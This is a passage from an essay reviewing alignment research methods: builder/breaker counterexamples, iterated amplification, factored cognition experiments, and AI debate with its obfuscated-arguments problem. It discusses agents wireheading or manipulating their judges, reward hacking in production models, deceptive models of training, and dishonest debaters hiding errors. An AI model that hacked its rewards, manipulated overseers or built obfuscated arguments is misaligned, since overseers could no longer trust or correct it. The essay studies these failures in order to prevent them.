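Christiano found a precedent in the early days of modern cryptography, when, he wrote, researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. Exact definitions came gradually, including semantic security, which requires roughly that an encrypted message reveal no usable information about its contents to an eavesdropper. Wei Dai asked why this comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, and pointed to systems that had turned out to be insecure despite their security proofs.

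Christiano replied that people don't expect a security proof to rule out every attack, and that theorists usually find it easy to describe attacks that a proof doesn't cover. He expected that people had described the attacks on Dai's examples hypothetically before anyone built those attacks, at least where experts had examined the designs, and that the attacks succeeded because security was a low priority. He suggested checking this with SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, by comparing the assumptions of a published proof with a modern implementation. He guessed that experts already knew of a material weakness. He also doubted that security was a close comparison for alignment, which seemed to him to be more about not creating an adversary. But he said that concrete cases of subtle and surprising mistakes might make him more pessimistic.

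If Christiano is right, the record in cryptography shows that experts can find the flaws and that organizations often ignore them. This supports the method, but an AI company might also ignore a failure story. Christiano wanted more than the absence of such stories before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic. He wanted researchers to prove whatever properties they could and to test the algorithm on inputs chosen to cause trouble. He also wanted developers to make the worst changes to the training procedure they could think of that the safety argument still allowed, and see what happened.

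### Beyond the worst case

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) applies the method to claims about probability as well as to the worst case. Demski sees it as a cooperative game in which both players map the same space of proposals. The builder is mainly responsible for not rejecting plans that could work, and the breaker for not accepting plans that could not.

The builder tries to argue for safety from a few explicit and plausible assumptions. The breaker tries to show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The breaker also looks for holes in the reasoning by describing cases in which every assumption holds and the outcome is still bad. Such a case may reveal a hidden assumption, as the cylinder did in the proof of Euler's formula. The builder can fill the hole by giving a more detailed argument or stating the missing assumption.

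When the builder claims only that a plan will probably work, the breaker's counterexamples have to be probable enough to matter. Suppose a plan works only if at least one of several coin flips comes up heads, and the breaker objects that they could all come up tails. With 10 coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore it. Demski adds that an improbable counterexample may still matter if it suggests many others like it, because together they may be too probable to dismiss.

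A game usually starts with informal plans and objections, and both become more formal as it goes on. A fiddly technical objection is therefore a good sign, because it suggests the breaker finds the informal plan plausible and wants to see the details. A breaker who thinks the whole idea is doomed should look for a counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. This saves the builder from changing one detail at a time and losing each round for the same reason.

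Demski's main example is training by feedback, in which developers reward an agent for behaviour they like. Their feedback is equally consistent with an agent that wants what they want and with one that models the feedback process and wants good feedback. The second agent might seize control of its reward signal, which researchers call wireheading, or manipulate the people who judge it. Feedback alone cannot rule this out, so the objection applies to every plan that uses only feedback. Demski does not predict that agents will do this, and thinks a plan relying on wireheading would be about as doomed as one relying on its absence.

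Demski then follows one attempted repair. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards that give it feedback only on the situation it is in, so nothing it experiences can contradict the hypothesis that the goal is whatever number the reward circuit puts out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt and colleagues, proposed giving feedback on other situations too. People could then describe a hypothetical case in which the agent tampers with its reward, and give that case a low value. This repair makes real progress, but the breaker still has a version of the same counterexample, because the agent might manipulate the people who judge the hypothetical cases.

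Demski also suggests measuring a plan's safety margin, the number of assumptions that can fail without defeating the case for safety. Suppose a plan has three separate arguments for safety, one from assumptions A and B, one from A and C, and one from B and C. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, but if two are false, none does, so the safety margin is 1. A plan with a single argument that needs all its assumptions has a margin of 0, and Demski writes that the field would love to have even that. The margin is easy to inflate by counting weak arguments as conclusive.

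The "deconfusion" in the essay's title means making a concept clear enough to reason with. Researchers who play the game on the whole alignment problem repeatedly get stuck on terms such as "agent", "optimization" and "values", and those are the terms to clarify. Demski recommends doing this before choosing a narrower problem, since a solution found in isolation may not fit into any overall plan. The exercise therefore helps with the gap that is hardest to criticize, the unstated route from research results to safe AI.

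### Does the method abandon simple plans too early?

In the comments on Demski's essay, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected that breakers keep treating speculative dangers as established, until the builder is exploring a small, contorted set of plans that no longer relate to the real problem. Turner still supports using counterexamples, and advises researchers to "break the solution, deeply understand why it breaks, and repeat."

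Turner's example is an agent that developers first train to predict and imitate data, then reward for approaching a diamond but not other objects. Turner conjectured that the agent would not begin with a detailed model of its own training. If the first rewards strengthened a concept of diamonds, a desire for reward itself might never develop. Turner admitted this could be wrong but thought experiments could greatly reduce the uncertainty. Researchers could find the concepts that influence the agent's early decisions and check how further training changes them. In Turner's experience, breakers tended to conclude that basic reinforcement learning obviously wouldn't work, when they should have asked under what conditions it would fail.

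ARC acknowledges part of this drawback in its account of the method. Ruling out algorithms on paper lets its researchers consider many ideas quickly, but they may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

Demski answered that a builder is free to make the same argument Turner made. A counterexample lowers the estimated value of a plan, and researchers should return to the plan if the alternatives turn out worse. If the breaker has found a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. Turner accepted this as a description of the ideal method, and said the criticism was of how Turner remembered people practising it.

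Demski and Turner still disagreed about how much experiments could show. Demski doubted that observations of current systems would tell us much about highly capable ones, and compared relying on them to working out what lies over the next hill by looking only at the near side. Demski also argued that a large enough network may from the start contain a part that models the training process, so training would have to select against it. Turner replied that this argument would apply to any training objective, even a perfect one. If so, either no training objective is enough on its own or the argument proves too much.

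Demski said that the problem of deceptive systems would be basically solved if researchers had a measure of simplicity and good reason to believe that it filtered out networks that model their own training. Popper asked for this kind of commitment, and it gives Turner's side a definite result to look for.

Later experience with commercial models gives each side some support. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that reinforcement learning in production has led to egregious misalignment when models engaged in reward hacking (getting rewards in ways their developers did not intend). Breakers were right to take this kind of failure seriously, and Turner was right that researchers could learn about it from real systems. But the essay also calls the version of the problem seen so far the easy one, so Demski's doubt about what comes next remains.

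## Iterated amplification: a dispute over whether small steps can add up

Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. People can often judge small questions well, so the idea is to answer large questions by combining many small judgements.

Each round of training has two steps. In the first, called amplification, a person H takes a question, splits it into smaller questions, gives these to many copies of the current AI assistant, and combines their answers. In the second, called distillation, developers train a new assistant to give the answers that this whole group would give, only faster. The new assistant replaces the old copies, and the next round begins. If Aₙ is the assistant after n rounds, then

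Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

Suppose A₀ imitates one person working alone, and H always asks ten smaller questions. A₁ then imitates a person with ten helpers, or 11 people in total. In A₂ each helper also has ten helpers, which makes 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 people, and A₃ imitates 1,111. If distillation lost nothing, the number of imitated people would grow with every round, while each did only a short piece of work. The pieces have to be short because developers need many training examples, and they can record far more examples of a day's work than of a year's.

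The argument for safety is an induction. If A₀ is aligned, and neither amplification nor distillation introduces misalignment, then every later assistant is aligned too. The plan also has to be competitive, so enough short pieces of work must add up to what an unsafe AI could do.

Christiano had no general method for splitting a hard question, and he had not settled how long each person would work or how closely the assistant had to imitate them. He also had only candidate methods for detecting an assistant that had learned something harmful.

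### Yudkowsky's objection to the plan as a whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized the proposal in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He complained that the proposal had "a lot of free variables". When he raised a difficulty, Christiano would fill in one gap in a way that seemed to make another difficulty worse. Yudkowsky's overall objection was that he could see no workable way to fill all the gaps at once.

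Showing that each option has a problem is a good way to criticize an unfinished plan, because it covers the different ways the plan could be completed. If people work for a year each, developers can't collect enough examples, and if they work for a day, they may never understand anything deep. But the critic has to know what the options are. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticizing his own misunderstanding of the plan, and on one point he was criticizing a version that Christiano had mostly given up.

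### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky used a counterexample to refute the general claim that a system of aligned parts is aligned. In it, many good people are trained to carry out the steps of a computer program by hand. None of them understands the program, so their goodness has no influence on what it does. The example seemed relevant to iterated amplification because Christiano had once described its group of people to Yudkowsky as living for a single day and passing messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole picture.

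Christiano replied that his argument had never depended on the general claim. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that did no harmful optimization, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned people could jointly carry out a harmful search without meaning to, and that the plan would then be "back to square one".

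One commenter accused Christiano of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment. Christiano answered that removing it was a goal, and listed several sources of pressure he was still struggling with, such as ideas that spread through the group because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are useful.

Yudkowsky had found a false lemma in the argument, and Christiano's version replaces it with the narrower claim that a group without harmful optimization stays aligned. That counts as a repair only if someone can check a group for harmful optimization. Christiano thought there were plausible ways to do this, but he did not have a finished test.

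Yudkowsky also doubted that repeated amplification would keep improving the answers. Christiano had compared amplification to AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go by searching ahead and training a network to predict the results of the search. The rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaGo always has an outside standard. Yudkowsky imagined a different network that plays slightly better if it runs for longer, up to a limit. He argued that training a second network to predict the moves the first would eventually settle on, and repeating this, would never get past the limit, because nothing outside the network indicates which moves are better.

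Christiano conceded that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He thought people would eventually reach good enough answers by thinking, even if each person had only a short time. His case therefore depended more heavily on the claim that short pieces of thought can add up.

### Whether the imitation can be close enough

An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in the proposal because it avoids what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of someone who would never add such a hidden function wouldn't add one either.

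But exact imitation may be harder than superhuman performance. Building a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games scholars would mistake for his. An AI that could imitate people exactly would probably have to be smarter than any of them, and developers would need some other way to make that AI safe. A looser imitation requires a less powerful AI but gives less assurance. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy of Christiano whose only difference was an IQ five points lower, but not one that merely fooled human observers, since it could hide anything people can't detect.

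Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped to solve the problem in two other ways. A smarter overseer, with access to the assistant's internal workings, would recognize harmful side effects of the assistant's actions. Developers would also search for situations in which the assistant might behave badly, or try to prove there were none. He called both problems hard, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible. Christiano thus did what Popper asked of advocates and named a result that would make him give up, although proving either impossible would be very difficult.

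The version Christiano had mostly given up was meant to get honest predictions from untrustworthy AIs. Developers would train a million predictors, hoping at least one was honest. When the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that had been wrong.

Yudkowsky calculated how many checks against a real person a dishonest predictor could survive if it shifted only one millionth of its probability onto harmful messages. Each check reduces its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by about one part in a million. The odds fall by a factor of e, or about 2.7, after a million checks and by a factor of about 1,100 after seven million. Some of the million predictors could gain a similar advantage by lucky bets, so Yudkowsky doubled the number of checks to 14 million, each of which requires a person to think for a day.

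Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a fixed number of checks for each bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons, and said he had offered it only as one possible approach. He also agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would be. The calculation therefore counts against one way of completing the proposal, but not against its other routes to reliability.

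### Whether short pieces of thought can produce deep insight

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that Christiano's system could not do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing all of them. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He asked how any number of them could invent a method that requires calculus, unless they were blindly running a program that understood calculus when they did not.

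Christiano suggested an experiment. Existing machine learning was far too weak to invent optimization algorithms, so he wanted to find simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions. He thought the system could do things that looked harder to him than Yudkowsky's example, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

In the comments, the disagreement depended heavily on the length of each piece. One commenter worried that people with very short tasks would become "human transistors", carrying out a computation that none of them understood. A defender of the proposal, apparently Christiano, asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The commenter thought this was plausible, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week,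 because ten minutes would be too short to absorb what the others had learned.

The defender suggested replacing a flash of insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions. The group would then only have to recognize a good solution. But a powerful search might find a bad solution that fooled the people checking it, so they would need a secure way to evaluate solutions. That task would have to be divisible as well.

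Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had described legitimate difficulties, but saw no reason to think they were as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He also thought most of them would affect other approaches, including MIRI's. Yudkowsky listed what would make him take a practical interest in the proposal. Among other things, imperfect imitations would have to preserve people's goodness and still combine into something powerful enough to matter. Developers would also have to manage with about 100 trustworthy people and a slowdown closer to 20-fold than a millionfold. Yudkowsky thought the plan did not work as it stood, but still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

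### Experiments on splitting up problems

Ought, a research non-profit, set out to test whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them into parts that others can solve without knowing the context, an idea it called factored cognition. The experiments used only people, so they tested whether dividing problems this way works, but not whether an AI would imitate the results safely.

In the autumn of 2018, Ought organized a relay in which programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles, each leaving notes and code for the next player, who had not seen the puzzle before. One person working alone would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers attempted 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total, and solved four.

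The most common difficulty was catching up on earlier players' work. Some players needed the full ten minutes to read the notes. One recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On the puzzle with the longest chain, 41 people worked in turn, and none of them fixed a mistake that was confined to one line of code.

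The relay is only weak evidence against iterated amplification. The players had little practice, there was no controlled comparison with people working alone, and many puzzles received only a few turns. Unlike Christiano's tree of questions, the relay also didn't require players to break a problem into questions and sub-questions. Ought (2018) described it as a way to see which strategies people invent without that requirement.

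*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Ought (2020), used arguments structured as trees. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert picked out quotations to rebut it. Judges who had not read the review saw one step of the argument at a time and estimated how likely a claim was, given the evidence in that step. Many of them judged several steps of the same argument, which may have given them extra context, although Ought discarded judgements when people reported that this had influenced them. The method accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely enough.

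Ought tested three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, arguments averaged 4.2 steps and included intermediate claims, each with its own quotations.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
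| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judging the steps separately was therefore enough to reject most false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. The results were also sensitive to how Ought analyzed the judgments. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought had to choose how to combine their estimates and what threshold to set for accepting a step. It made these choices after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Under two other settings, accuracy at depth 2 was 59% and 55%.

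The most important comparison for iterated amplification is between depth 1 and depth 2, because the proposal only works if deeper trees do better than shallow ones. The experiment didn't show a significant difference between them, even though some depth-2 judges had slightly more text. Ought suggested that the two depths might be too close together, and hoped that a depth-5 tree would eventually handle claims that a depth-2 tree could not.

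Some of the mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was describing immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, but the clues were scattered through the text and the rebuttal was limited to 200 characters. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky feared, an understanding of the whole that none of the parts contains. Ought believed that larger trees and rebuttals in the critics' own words would help, but had not yet tried them.

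EleutherAI, an open research group, tried factored cognition on nested arithmetic problems with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Mistakes became more common as the problems got deeper. Some of this is expected, because every step has to be right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, so steps that are 99% reliable give a correct 100-step answer only 37% of the time. EleutherAI also suspected that the individual steps had become too complex for the model, in which case the method had not split the problem into easy parts.

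Those models are now far out of date, so their trouble with arithmetic is weak evidence about what current models can do. Having a stronger model solve a harder problem would not settle the dispute, because the model might already know enough to solve the whole problem from one part of it. A fair test would limit what each copy sees and knows, and check whether adding layers lets the group solve problems it otherwise could not.

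In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the defender had predicted that people could probably learn to split up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimization without becoming human transistors, and that good demonstrations might come within one or two years. Two years later, someone asked whether they had. The defender replied that progress had been reasonable on easier questions, including some physics problems, but much slower than hoped, and invited the critic to check again in a year and count a continued lack of progress as further evidence.

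### Inaccessible information

Bilingual people have learned from an enormous number of sentences, and can't state most of what they know as rules. If someone splits a translation into pieces too small to trigger that knowledge, the group working on the pieces may translate worse than one bilingual person would alone. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, made this argument. Christiano accepted that amplification would lose some abilities this way, but hoped the system could recover them by learning from data.

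The objection also applies to safety. People's sense of what it means to be helpful, or to leave someone else in control, may be as hard to put into words as their knowledge of a language. Splitting a task into small enough pieces could lose that sense too, leaving a system that follows instructions too literally.

Christiano later developed a more general failure story about what he called inaccessible information, which is information an AI has learned but developers can't reliably train it to report. For example, developers can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say next, but not its account of what she is thinking, even if the model uses a representation of her thoughts to make the prediction.

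*My research methodology* describes an AI that learns how the world works by searching through many possible models and keeping one that predicts a large collection of videos. The model can also predict events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. These predictions are valuable and have no good substitute. But the search involved far more computation than the assistants can repeat when someone asks them a question, and too many intermediate results for them to memorize. The assistants therefore can't reconstruct the reasons for believing the model, however they divide the work.

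If developers then refuse to use the model, they fall behind competitors who use it. But if they use it to choose plans, they may choose one that fakes the video, as in Christiano's first example, through a computer that nobody is watching. The assistants can't warn the developers because they can't access the part of the model that contains the relevant facts.

The story applies to every version of amplification in which the assistants' knowledge comes only from splitting questions. Christiano then turned to imitative generalization, in which amplified assistants might still help people understand the notes. So he kept amplification as a possible component but no longer expected it to be enough by itself.

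### Why the translation objection took years to count

In a comment on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is good enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Shah recalled that in about 2016 people had raised translation and flashes of insight as hard cases for amplification. He saw inaccessible information as mostly a clearer and more general statement of the same objection, and asked why the objection hadn't counted earlier.

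Christiano answered that he had probably always had a story about how amplification might fail, but that his view of how much it needed to change had shifted. He remembered discussing translation at a workshop, probably in 2016. At the time, he believed the people in the tree could do the learning themselves, so a group that knew no German could work out the language by studying the data. The challenge in translation would then be keeping that learning process aligned, which he already considered a major open problem. Until mid-2017, he thought something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes.

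By early 2018, Christiano had concluded that it needed more fundamental additions, and he discussed this with colleagues at OpenAI. He said his views had stopped changing so quickly in large part because he had moved into applied work in 2016. He also had only a vague idea at first of what a safe system would have to know about its own plans, and he needed many examples to make the requirement clear. In 2020, when Wei Dai asked about the apparent change of mind, Christiano said that the account he published that year mostly clarified hard cases he had described a year and a half earlier.

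The objection also changed over time. A commenter who had written about translation and amplification in 2016 was unsure how closely that version was related to the one in Christiano's 2020 account. The earlier version left open the reply that the group could learn the language for itself. In the later version, that reply may fail because the group would need intermediate results that it can neither remember nor recompute. Even so, Christiano did not think it was obvious that the original approach couldn't work, and said nobody had yet written up a very clean argument.

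Under the worst-case standard that Christiano described in 2021, the translation story would probably have ruled out the original proposal as early as 2016. He had some reason to keep working on amplification, since he had a possible repair in mind. But others could have judged the repair sooner if he had published it with the objection and said what would show that it failed.

Translation was also only one of several possible flaws to consider. Christiano now thought that amplification would probably fail with very large trees even if a model could memorize them, for reasons that experiments on debate later revealed. He thought he should have seen this in advance too, but there had been "too many possibly-broken things to give each one the attention they deserved".

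## Debate: a counterexample found in trials and a partial repair

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two competing AI systems as a way to train AI on questions that people cannot judge directly. Iterated amplification bases an answer on a whole tree of small judgements. In debate, the two systems pick out a single branch of such a tree, and a person judges only the claim at its end.

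In debate, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself many times. Afterwards, they could use its opening answers without holding a debate.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents advise someone choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person could never compare every destination but can check that last statement. The agents don't have to list the beaches and the weather, because each attacks the other's weakest point. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie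 than to refute a lie.

### What the idealized model proves

To study the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice wins a debate on question q if

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

This means Alice has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (y₁), Alice has a further statement x₂, and so on until H accepts. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, such as who wins a game of Go with a limit on turns. Without the agents, H could answer only questions that take polynomial time.

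For example, a debate can do this for a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Until then, the judge has only had to add and subtract. Bob can expose a wrong total as long as he always knows which half is wrong.

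To know that, Bob may have to count the primes. He can do so in the proof, which assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power. For the result to hold in real training, agents with limited computing power would still have to be able to find each other's errors. Self-play would also have to reach near-optimal play and stay there, and people would have to judge the final statements correctly. For the method to be competitive, the agents would have to end up about as capable as AI trained without safety measures.

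Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and left most of the testing to others. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels. This tested whether competing agents can inform a weak judge, but not whether they can find a well-hidden error, because they could see the whole image.

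### Trials with human debaters

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported trials in which people played both the debaters and the judge. One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other a wrong one. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the problems were simple but counterintuitive, and most came from the book *Thinking Physics*. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which was meant to select careful readers who found the physics hard.

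The trials exposed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them:

- Dishonest debaters gave vague answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Under the new rules, each side had to state a set of explicit claims, and the next round examined one of them.
- Some made statements that were true one by one but misleading together. The judge's options came to include the question of which side's claims better supported its answer.
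- Some used an ambiguous phrase early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent from the moment of the original statement. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the trials a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.
- A debater could ask the same question again and again to keep the debate from ending. Choosing where the debate went next now cost a small part of the debater's score.

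Barnes and Christiano also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest one claims 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. They switched to a score based on the logarithm of the probability. With this score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 each time the event happens and loses about 5.3 each time it doesn't, for a net loss of about 8.6 over 100 such questions.

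These changes are repairs because each produced a more precisely defined game that dishonest debaters could try to beat. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extended the theoretical result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

### An error that neither debater can find

None of the rule changes fixed the next problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew contained an error, though neither knew where it was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

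Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is wrong. Checking a step takes work, so the judge samples ten at random. The judge has a 1% chance of finding the error. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees ten sound steps, as they would with a correct argument. To have an even chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 500 steps.

The honest debater can say only that the conclusion is wrong and that each step has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the reason. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. So when a long argument passes a spot check, the judge must risk either accepting a false argument or rejecting a true one. Small doubts make this worse because they compound, like the errors in factored cognition. A judge who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 steps should be only about 37% sure of the conclusion.

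Barnes and Christiano also gave a method for making such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way. To defend A, for example, the debater picks another uncertain statement B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". Both are true if A is true; otherwise exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false.

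Barnes and Christiano's simplest example used RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but there was no known efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater could pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They thought honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were also long and fragile. In their examples of honest arguments, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim.

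The evidence was limited. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied, but when a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier, when they pointed out that optimal play might take too much computation. The trials also showed that people can often produce such cases in ordinary language, on questions that nobody chose for the purpose.

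The faulty assumption is that an honest agent with limited computing power can find the error. If the debaters could check all 1,000 steps, the honest one would do so and win. The assumption can fail when they know the answer by a shortcut. An experienced physicist may be rightly 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano therefore lowered their expectations. They now expected debate between agents limited to polynomial time to settle only questions in the class MA, whose answers have proofs short enough for a debater to write out in full.

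The counterexample also applies to iterated amplification, where someone may split a question into smaller questions that the model can't answer. It doesn't apply to arguments short enough to check, or to robust arguments, which fail only if many of their steps are wrong. Later researchers tried to repair debate by relying on one or the other.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced the computationally unlimited honest debater with one that needs only a polynomial amount of computation. In the simplest version of the game, Alice writes out every step of the argument in a form that a person could judge, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Because each step is now small, Bob can find one wrong step in 1,000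 by reading them all.

This repair requires Alice to write out the entire argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this may be too much. A trained model may have efficient shortcuts that people can't follow. Suppose its reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to justify to a person. The full argument then has a million steps. The original problem returns if Alice writes only the first 1,000 and expands whichever one Bob challenges. That takes only 2,000 steps in all, but Bob may not know which of the first 1,000 is wrong.

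Doubly-efficient debate is safe from obfuscated arguments because it avoids the large, unwritten arguments that debate was meant to handle. This narrows debate's scope, but the narrowing is very explicit and comes with a proof for what remains.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to examining a single branch, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges the final claim. Alice's reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error, but if she names the wrong direction, she is penalized in the same proportion.

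The 1,024 assertions show how this helps. Suppose Alice splits a false claim in two, then splits one of the halves, and so on for ten rounds. Bob knows there is one error but not where it is. Bob gives each half a 50% chance of being true, then gives 75% to each part of the half Alice splits next, and finally gives 1,023/1,024 to a single assertion. If Alice can't locate the error either, Alice's best bet is that Bob's last estimate is too low. That bet wins 1/1,024 of a point 1,023 times in 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point the other time, so on average Alice earns nothing from the last round.

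An honest Alice needs a way to earn more than that. Suppose all the assertions are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice can bet that Bob's last estimate is too low and be sure of winning, but she still wins only 1/1,024 of a point. Bob has denied a true conclusion while making almost no error on any one assertion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer flips between true and false with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then flips with probability at most ρ × ε. The smaller ρ is, the harder it is for small errors to overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion requires all of 1,000 subclaims to be true, ρ is 1,000. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is about 4.

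The main theorem has two parts. In both, d is the number of levels in the argument.

- If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and the argument is ρ-stable, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob keeps Alice's average reward down to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here p is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

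Together these mean that if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as possible, Alice does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. Only the first part requires stability. When no stable argument exists, the game rejects true conclusions along with false ones, which is safer than accepting false ones.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding because Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the right answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. The guarantee is also about averages over many questions, so a particular debate can still end with the wrong verdict.

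The first version of the theorem was wrong. According to the July 2026 revision of the paper, the 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance of one subclaim given the others. Three new co-authors found the mistake and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. Because the claim was exact, outsiders could find the faulty definition and replace it.

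### Whether the repair answers the original problem

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the result online in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and Barnes replied in the comments. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The 2020 problem was to tell a class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the new game still could not handle the examples in the original post and that the paper's title was a bit misleading.

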